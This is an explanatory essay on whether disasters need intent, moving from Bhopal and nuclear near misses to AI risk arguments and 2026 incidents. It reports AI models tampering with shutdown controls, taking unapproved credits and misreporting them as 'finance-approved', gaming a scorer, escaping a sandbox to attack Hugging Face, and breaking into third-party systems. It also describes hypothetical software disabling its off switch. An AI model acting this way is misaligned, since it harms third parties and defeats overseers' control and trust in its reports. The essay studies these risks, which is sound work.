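The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but has plenty of slack. Perrow thought that a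 nuclear power station has both properties, so small failures will sometimes combine in a way nobody has imagined and spread before anyone understands them.

*The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) traces the hazard at Bhopal to a series of well-meant savings and repairs. The parent company's standards called for stainless steel, because rust makes methyl isocyanate turn into a solid that clogs pipes. The Indian engineers used cheaper carbon steel for the vent pipes, which they could justify because a stream of nitrogen meant to prevent fires also kept out the moist air that causes rust.

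Then the pumps that moved the liquid proved unreliable, so the staff began using nitrogen pressure to push it out of the tanks. To build up the pressure, they had to close a vent valve, which stopped nitrogen from flowing through the vent pipes. The pipes rusted and clogged. Workers began washing them out with water, which had to be kept away from the tank, while the deposits prevented valves from sealing properly. The people who approved cheaper pipes could not easily have foreseen that a pump problem would bring water hoses near the tank. The system was also tightly coupled, because the reaction gave off heat, which made it run faster.

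Even so, Perrow did not count Bhopal as a normal accident, because its managers had neglected precautions that they fully understood. He had a point, since a disconnected flare can be explained without a theory of complexity. The Therac-25 fits his theory better, because it had a fault that appeared only if a practised typist corrected one particular mistake within eight seconds. Perrow was also struck by how seldom a large release of poison kills thousands. Such a death toll requires a dense settlement, the wrong weather and people who have had no warning, a combination he called the "Union Carbide factor".

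Other researchers thought Perrow too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that handled dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, jets land on a short moving deck among fuel and explosives, and much of the crew is young and changes constantly. The Berkeley group attributed the good safety record to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and a habit of letting whoever sees a problem act on it, so that even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

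The two theories disagree most clearly about backups. High-reliability researchers hold that a second safeguard catches what the first misses. Perrow replied that a backup also adds parts that can interact, hides failures from operators, and tempts managers to run the system harder.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that ought to have favoured the optimists, because everyone involved understood the stakes, the military had money and discipline, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Finding frequent and dangerous failures there would considerably strengthen Perrow's theory, so Sagan searched the archives for near misses.

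On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers called an emergency conference. Fighter jets took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes the officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Everyone involved, including whoever was working with the exercise data, was doing a job meant to protect the country. Seven months later a faulty computer chip set off another false warning.

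Sagan also found cases where a safeguard had created the danger. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland. It was there partly to watch over the base's missile-warning radar in case communications failed. If it had hit the radar, commanders in the United States could have mistaken the sudden loss of contact for the start of an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. This set off alarms at nearby airfields, and at one of them, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

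Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more than the high-reliability theorists. Secrecy and fear of blame had also kept the military from learning much from its mistakes. A high-reliability theorist can reply that all of these alarms ended harmlessly. That reply is reasonable for 1979, when officers checked independent sensors, but weaker for Thule, where the safeguard itself was the hazard and the crash site was a matter of chance. Sagan's cases make it hard to credit good organisation alone for the absence of an accidental nuclear war, but they do not show how close any of these incidents came to causing one.

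### Looking for a culprit

After a disaster, people want to know who caused it, and a company may have its own reasons for blaming someone. In March 1985, Union Carbide officials said that someone might have deliberately pumped the water into the tank, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. The chairman, Warren Anderson, added that they had "not used the word 'sabotage'". By November, a vice president said that they had "all but ruled out anything but a deliberate act", although the company had never suggested who might have had a motive, according to the newspaper's *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. In *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, Kalelkar (1988), a consultant whose firm Union Carbide had hired, blamed a disgruntled worker with a water hose. Years later, according to Deccan Herald's *Union Carbide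 says executives not to blame for Bhopal*, a spokesman still said that nobody in the plant's management could have foreseen or prevented the sabotage.

Broughton reports that numerous independent sources have discredited this story. Macleod is more cautious and describes four competing theories, of which sabotage is only one:

- Workers washing a filter over 100 metres away let water run back through shared pipes. Indian government scientists accepted this version, but critics doubt that the water had enough pressure to get there.
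- Water and other contaminants seeped in over several weeks.
- Somebody connected a water hose in mistake for a nitrogen hose. Investigators dismissed this because the lines had different colours and nozzles, but Macleod points out that about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars.
- A worker connected the water hose on purpose. The evidence is circumstantial, including a missing pressure gauge and altered log sheets.

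Macleod thinks it is now too late to be sure. But even if the sabotage theory were true, it would not show that disasters need intent. In Kalelkar's version, the worker wanted to spoil a tank of chemicals, not to kill thousands of people. The death toll would still have depended on the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare, and the search for a saboteur draws attention away from them.

People can also go wrong by accepting an innocent explanation too early. Soviet officials blamed bad meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, rather than anyone at the facility. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Meselson himself at first found this plausible enough to doubt the American view that spores had escaped by accident.

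The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is harder to classify. That September, US regulators reported that a large investment fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to the volume of trading. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The regulators accused nobody of wrongdoing. But in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, which is known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

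Sarao meant to deceive other traders, and he had been doing so on the day of the crash. How much he contributed to it is still disputed, and many economists think he contributed little. He wanted small price movements that he could profit from and didn't need a crash. Like Robert Morris, whose worm disabled much of the early internet in 1988, he acted deliberately but didn't intend the damage that made him famous. An investigator who looks only for a wrongdoer will find one and may stop before reaching the selling program.

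### How far the record reaches

These cases refute the claim that large technological harm needs someone who intends it. Nobody has suggested that the Texas operator or CrowdStrike's engineers wanted what happened, and the harm from CFCs was also clearly unintended, though the sabotage theory might seem to leave Bhopal open to doubt. The cases do not show how common accidental disasters are compared with deliberate ones, because they were chosen for being unintended. They also do not show whether deliberate disasters cause more extensive harm.

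These accidents also do not show that an accident could end humanity. The highest estimates for Bhopal add up to about 30,000 deaths, about 0.3% of the 10 million that some scholars require for a global catastrophe. Most of these accidents also had natural limits. A gas cloud thins as it spreads, and anthrax does not pass from person to person.

CFCs come closest to an exception, because the damage was global and lasted for decades. In 2009, atmospheric scientists led by Paul Newman calculated that without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. People prevented that, but they were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If the industry had used bromine instead, he thought, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons,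 by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for. Even that would not necessarily have caused extinction.

No technological accident has ended civilisation, which is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of such an accident had been 3.7% a year since the first nuclear weapons, about eighty years ago, there would still have been a 5% chance of avoiding one for the whole period (0.963^80). The absence of such an accident is therefore strong evidence against yearly risks well above 3.7%, but hardly any evidence against a yearly risk of 0.1%, which would add up to almost 10% over a century. The record is also limited because only survivors can consult it, so they would find no human extinction in it however dangerous the past had been.

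Old accidents are even less informative about a technology that did not exist when they happened. To assess such a technology, someone has to work out how it could fail, how far the failure would spread, and whether people could still stop it once they noticed.

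## How could AI cause a catastrophe that nobody wants?

Researchers describe two main ways AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody intends. A single powerful system could pursue a goal that differs from what its makers wanted. Or many systems could do roughly what their owners want, but competition among the owners could lead to a result that none of them would have chosen. The catastrophe they have in mind is usually human extinction or an irreversible loss of people's control over their future. Nothing like this has happened, so the evidence is mostly arguments, small experiments and historical comparisons.

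### One system with the wrong goal

The argument about a single system has four premises:

1. It is hard to state a goal so that it covers everything people care about.
2. Capable systems find ways of reaching a goal that their makers did not expect.
3. For most goals, it helps to have more resources and to stay switched on.
4. A sufficiently capable system could overcome people's attempts to correct it.

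The mathematician Norbert Wiener put forward versions of the first two in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). People often said at the time that a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. Wiener replied that after 10 to 20 hours of training, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

Wiener compared machines to the magic in old tales, which grants wishes literally. In the story of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum production might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. He warned people to check, before starting a machine they could not stop in time, that its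 goal was what they truly wanted and not just a "colorful imitation" of it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a more recent example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People who want to save lives ask a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the quickest way to test its drugs.

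Thorstad, a critic of the argument, accepts that small failures of this kind are common. One simulated agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another agent was correctly rewarded for opening chests with keys, but it learned the wrong goal. When keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

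The third premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued that almost any advanced AI would develop certain drives, whatever its purpose. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture on his paper, he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More energy, matter and computing power would help it play, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting people to get them. Omohundro said that such a robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is unfortunate because it suggests cruelty, which his argument doesn't require.

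*The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned these ideas into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, an AI clever enough to threaten humanity would not necessarily value it. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligence built to make paper clips gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms. However, orthogonality is only a claim about which minds are possible, not about which goals a company's training methods will produce.

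Speed is one reason to believe the fourth premise. Wiener pointed out that a car may hit a wall before its driver can react, and that a fast machine could likewise finish its task before people understand what it is doing. Omohundro added that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to its goal as another problem to solve.

In Russell's story, the patients, the doctors and the developers all want a cure. The developers could in principle prevent the disaster by stating the goal better or testing the system for longer. The hospital could prevent it by keeping the system away from patients, and whoever holds the switch could do so by turning the system off. The four premises are reasons to expect each of these safeguards to fail. The argument doesn't depend on whether the system itself could be said to intend the harm.

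### Does the argument assume a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of an ambitious alpha male onto intelligence. He argues that intelligence is the ability to work out how to get what one wants, and that it does not imply wanting power. In 2019, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued that people seek dominance because they descend from social primates that competed for rank. Machines have no such ancestors, they argued, so engineers would have to build in the drive deliberately.

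This objection is fair when applied to films about robot uprisings, but the usual reply is that an AI could cause a catastrophe just by being indifferent to people. Russell made this argument in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

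Suppose the software at a dam has a single goal, to generate as much electricity as possible. It would generate 100 units this year without interference, but there is a 10% chance that the operator will shut it down on the first day to protect campers downstream. If the software leaves the off switch alone, the expected output is 90 units. If it can disable the switch, and doing so uses 1 unit of electricity, the expected output is 99. Software that always picks the option with the higher expected output will disable the switch. Its calculation has no term for hatred, fear, rank or the campers' safety.

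LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out the safeguards. At the dam, the designers could subtract 20 units for disabling the switch. This would reduce that option's value to 79, so the software would leave the switch alone. But the designers would also have to think of other ways the software could keep the power on, such as sending the operator a false message that the campers have gone home. Russell and LeCun therefore disagree more about engineering than about psychology. They differ over whether designers can list the things they don't want and set a penalty for each, and whether they will find out about mistakes in time.

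In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument that a chess-playing machine would resist being switched off, whereas people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. Specialists still disagree about whether machines have goals at all. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, one participant attributed harm to "human values imprinted into the model" rather than to goals of the AI's own. Another replied that even a system that only imitates language could do harmful things that no human intended, and was willing to call this pursuing a goal.

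The remark about imprinted values also weakens LeCun's point about evolution. Language models learn from text by and about people, many of whom want power and fear death. A model could pick up something like those drives by imitation, even though it didn't evolve and no designer meant it to have them.

### What indifference leaves open

Replacing malice with indifference makes the argument more plausible, but complete indifference to people is also a strong assumption. Thorstad makes this point by separating three claims:

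- power would help agents with many different goals;
- many agents will therefore pursue power;
- many will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control.

He accepts the first but denies that the others follow. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to people's loss of control, or so much weight to something else that nothing can outweigh it.

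Thorstad also doubts that the old examples of badly stated goals still apply, because they come from simple systems whose designers had to express a goal as a formula, while a language model understands what people mean. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine itself a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise what people want, but much weaker evidence about what a model will do when it has tools, a deadline and an obstacle, since a person can also describe the right thing and then not do it.

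Some researchers have tried to prove the third premise mathematically. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, is based on counting possible preferences. Suppose that a far-sighted agent must choose between switching off, which leads to one outcome for ever, and entering a room with three possible outcomes, where it can stay in whichever it likes best. The four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways. Switching off comes first in only 6, so the agent stays on in the other 18. The more outcomes the room has, the smaller the share of rankings in which the agent switches off.

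Thorstad replies by adding what he calls Dreamland, a sealed region in which the agent can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 97 outcomes and the room still contains 3, then 97% of rankings put a Dreamland outcome first, and by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. If a sensible agent would instead see 97 ways of counting sheep as much the same thing, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original conclusion about switching off loses its support too. Developers also train a model towards particular values rather than picking them at random, although the training may not produce the values they intended.

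*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether AI systems will catastrophically resist shutdown. It argues that the theoretical case for this needs substantial extra assumptions and the experimental case needs much more evidence.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models ordinary office and computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and could take credits from another team without the required approval. In other jobs, the agent could tamper with the controls that were about to shut down its machine. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), though the shortcut was allowed in some of those runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took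 a shortcut.

The models took the shortcut more often when it was more useful, as Omohundro would have predicted. When the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them the task was critical had no effect. Several models also misdescribed what they had done, and one reported an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Even so, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of a coherent plan against the users. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, reminding them of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

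The experiment supports a modest version of the third premise, in which some models use forbidden means when they face obstacles. It provides little evidence about the extreme version, because taking 500 credits from another department is far less drastic than taking over the world. The fourth premise is also unsettled, because it depends on how capable future systems become relative to the people and other AIs trying to stop them. The second premise is the least controversial of the four.

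An argument with several uncertain steps is also less likely to be right than any one of them. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 41%. At 50% each, the chance is 6%, which would still be an enormous risk of human extinction.

### Wrong goals or inconsistent errors?

An AI might also do damage without pursuing any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure to expect from more capable models. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

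Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose gate-control software should release 100 units of water. One program releases 110 every time. Its bias is 10 and its variance is zero, so its incoherence is 0%. A second, unreliable program releases 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average release is correct and its variance is 100, so its incoherence is 100%. Both programs have the same squared error, and either could drown someone, but only the first behaves as if it had a slightly wrong target.

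Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. The effect of size was mixed. In one family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal persistently. The accompanying blog post imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

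Critics accepted the result about long reasoning more readily than the conclusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong writer RobertM, points out that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent despite hardly ever being wrong. A rock would count as perfectly coherent, and a superintelligence that dominated humanity could count as less coherent than a human. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or improved as models grew. The research team replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and promised a revision.

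*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of the main finding. On some questions, a long chain of reasoning may make more wrong answers plausible than a short chain can. If so, the questions would cause long reasoning and scattered answers to go together, whatever model was answering. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure combines failures that have at least three different causes.

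The most important limit, which Hägele and colleagues state themselves, is that the training goal and the intended goal were about the same in their tests. If developers train a model on a badly chosen goal, then as it becomes more capable it could learn that goal fully, stop making random errors, and reliably pursue the wrong thing. Wiener and Russell worried about this situation, and the experiments did not reproduce it.

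Even on the most favourable reading, the paper does not reassure anyone who fears accidents, though it does suggest that accidents would take a different form. Random errors tend to differ between copies of a model, so they are less likely to bring down every system at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. An inconsistent system also would not steadily resist people's attempts to correct it. It would do the most damage where a single wrong action is enough to cause serious harm and cannot be undone.

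### Two companies that both prefer safety

Competition can create danger even if no system has a wrong goal and everyone understands the risk. Suppose two companies are about to release a powerful AI, and each can finish its safety tests or cut them short to save time. They are competing for a market worth 100 (the numbers here are invented). If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one cuts testing, it gets 80 and its rival gets 20. Each company that cuts testing also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each company 100.

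If only company A cuts testing, it gets 80 minus an expected loss of 10, or 70, while B gets 20 minus 10. If both cut testing, each gets 50 minus 20. The payoffs are:

| | B finishes its tests | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

The two companies face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 50 if both test and 30 if both cut testing, so both would prefer that both test. But each company does better by cutting, whatever the other does. If B tests, A gets 70 by cutting and 50 by testing. If B cuts, A gets 30 by cutting and 10 by testing. The same is true for B. So both cut testing, both end up worse off, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 20%.

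Neither leader wants a catastrophe or is mistaken about the odds, but each knowingly accepts the risk to gain market share. This is closer to recklessness than to malice or innocent error. Either company could halve the danger by testing even if the other did not, but it would lose 20 by doing so. A promise to test would not be enough, since each would gain 20 by breaking it. A regulator could solve the problem by fining companies more than 20 for cutting tests, if it could detect the cuts. The companies could also solve it themselves if they could inspect each other's work, or if they expected to deal with each other often enough that cheating would hurt them later.

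The example is less convincing if the catastrophe is extinction. Cutting testing gains a company 30 and adds a 10% chance of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the loss is below 300. Any sane executive would put extinction far above that. Two companies would race towards extinction only if their leaders also believed that their own shortcuts added very little risk. An executive who puts the loss at 10,000 would still cut testing if she thought this added less than 0.3% to the risk. That belief is convenient for her and hard for anyone to check. Companies are also likely to ignore most of the harm to outsiders, which the table leaves out.

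### The production web

Critch and Russell's story of the "production web", in *TASRA*, extends this pressure from two companies to the whole economy. (This Russell is the author of the cancer example.) Software firms sell an assistant that helps managers make profitable decisions, and within a few years software and robots can do almost any job. For a long time this goes well. Goods become cheaper, life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. The story can be broken into steps:

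| Step | What people want | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers let the software run their departments | Better decisions and less work | Developers and regulators, by limiting what the software may decide |
| Companies replace nearly all their staff | To match their rivals' prices | Governments acting together; a company that holds out alone goes under |
| Automated companies trade mainly with each other | Faster deals | Boards and auditors, if they can still follow the records |
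| The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen | Nobody wants this | Governments, at the price of a long economic collapse or a war |

The software has learned its aims by imitating business leaders, so it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Those aims did little harm while companies needed human workers and customers. Once the automated companies can supply one another with everything they need, they no longer have a commercial reason to keep people alive, even if no program rebels or malfunctions.

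Stopping the process would do little harm at the beginning, when few people see a reason to stop it, but would be ruinous at the end. Critch and Russell compare the web of automated companies to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find hard even to regulate. They propose something like the inspection of food and drugs, including reports on any large use of computing power. They also want a regulator that can watch how these companies interact around the world, because an inspector who looked at each company separately might find nothing wrong.

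The outcome of this story depends on some generous assumptions. Governments regularly break up companies, tax them and seize their property, but in the story they do none of this until they depend on the web for survival. Nobody notices the crucial stage, when the web turns from helpful to harmful. The companies' directors do become worried, however, so the failure is partly that people who can see something is wrong don't coordinate.

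### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why such a process might be hard to stop. One of its authors is David Krueger, who objected to calling AI catastrophes accidents. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. In the United States, around 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers profit from providing it, and because she has done work that somebody else wanted.

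The same holds for governments. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A ruler also needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and replaces soldiers and police, these pressures weaken, even if people can still vote. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of the pressures that helped create them.

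Gradual loss of control to AI "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme", according to Kulveit and colleagues. A company adopts AI because its competitors do, a government because it fears falling behind other governments, and a lonely person because an AI companion is always patient. This can happen even if every system does exactly what its user asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents.

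Fixing one part of the problem can make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions companies leave to AI, limiting how much influence AI systems can accumulate, and strengthening people's control over institutions. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

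How bad the result would be depends on how far the process goes. In the milder version, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. Nobody has to die, so this is a catastrophe only if the term includes an irreversible loss of humanity's potential. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford food. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that AI will replace human workers almost completely, whereas earlier machines changed the work people did.

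In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, AI causes a long series of lesser harms, including misinformation, loss of privacy, unfair automated decisions, and political and economic instability. Each harm leaves society a little less resilient, until a shock comes that it cannot survive.

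A dam can fail in the same way. Suppose that its spillway can carry a flood of 100 units, that each neglected repair reduces this capacity by 5, and that the autumn flood usually reaches 60. After eight neglected repairs, the spillway can just carry the usual flood. After the ninth, it can carry only 55, and the next autumn flood destroys the dam. Neither that flood nor the ninth neglected repair was worse than those before it, though an investigator could blame either. The people who put off the repairs were only trying to save money.

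Kasirzadeh counts malicious uses of AI among the lesser harms, so the people behind those harms may have all sorts of motives. A fraudster who floods a country with fake news reports wants money, and an enemy who then attacks its power grid may want to win a war. Both intend harm, but neither needs to intend the collapse of civilisation. Kasirzadeh does not specify how much damage is too much and leaves that threshold to other work. Without it, nobody can tell whether a society is close to collapse or going through a temporary decline.

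All the gradual scenarios give people a long time to react, and sometimes they do. Governments restricted CFCs within thirteen years of the first published warning that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer. But that problem had an unusually clear cause, the manufacturers were few, and the hole in the ozone layer could be measured. Substitutes also let people keep their refrigerators. To halt the production web or gradual disempowerment, companies and states would have to stop using AI for work it does better and more cheaply, and each would lose by stopping first.

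## Can an AI system itself intend harm?

Whether an AI system can intend harm depends on what "intend" means. If it means choosing a harm as a step towards a goal, some AI systems probably already do this. If it requires consciousness, nobody knows whether any AI system can intend harm. The question became practical in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other companies' computer systems during tests, and investigators tried to work out what the models had known and wanted.

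### Three accounts of machine intent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive account in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). One could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He argued that if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them. On this view, we have evidence that a system intends something when assuming so predicts its behaviour, especially in situations the predictor has not seen before. Even a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm, though in such a simple case the description adds almost nothing.

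Other researchers define intent by causes and by what would have happened otherwise. Hal Ashton, in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2022), starts from criminal law. Roughly, under Ashton's definition, a program directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, expected that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. To apply this definition, an investigator needs to know the program's objective and what it predicted its actions would lead to.

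In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) test whether an agent intended an outcome by asking if it would still have had a reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose gate-control software is programmed to value lowering a reservoir at 10 units, with a loss of 1 unit for opening the gate and no weight given to the camper downstream. Opening the gate is worth 9 and leaving it shut is worth 0, so the software opens it and the camper drowns.

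- If another outlet was going to lower the reservoir anyway, opening the gate would be worth 9 and leaving it shut 10. The software would leave it shut, so lowering the reservoir was its reason for acting, and it intended that.
- If the camper was going to drown anyway, opening the gate would still be worth 9 and leaving it shut 0. His death was no part of the reason, so the software did not intend it.

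The result is different if the software opens the gate only because the camper is about to cut its power. If he were certain to drown anyway, the software would not need to open it, so his death is a chosen means. Investigators can apply a version of this test from outside by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

The third account holds that intent requires consciousness. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle distinguished real intentions from "as-if" ones, such as when water runs downhill as if it wanted to reach the sea, though it has no desires. Searle allowed that people have unconscious intentions, but only because these could in principle become conscious. On his view, a machine's behaviour could not show intent unless there were also some independent reason to think the machine was conscious, and there is no agreed test for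 that.

Whichever account is right, people can easily read too much into behaviour. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming AI to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Striking anecdotes impressed researchers until Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of the signs imitated the trainers. Summerfield and colleagues say the AI research similarly relies too much on anecdotes, has too few controlled comparisons, and readily describes models in words such as "wants" and "pretends" without a theory to justify them.

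### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were told to hack but not to leave the test environment. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

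Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to work out the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to notice. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, METR classified 97 as looking for information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they expected, so the attack did not raise their scores.

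Anthropic then searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outsiders' systems. In July, Anthropic had reported three incidents across six runs. In each of the seven runs, the task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

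- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, mistook a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the target down. It broke into an unrelated system nearby and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
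- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times in all to give up, but the command for doing so did not work, and it entered a third party's machine.

Anthropic found that the models' reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also found that they were reckless, meaning they were willing to do harmful things to complete a task. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is the company's judgement of its own products. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too, with access to staff and transcripts.

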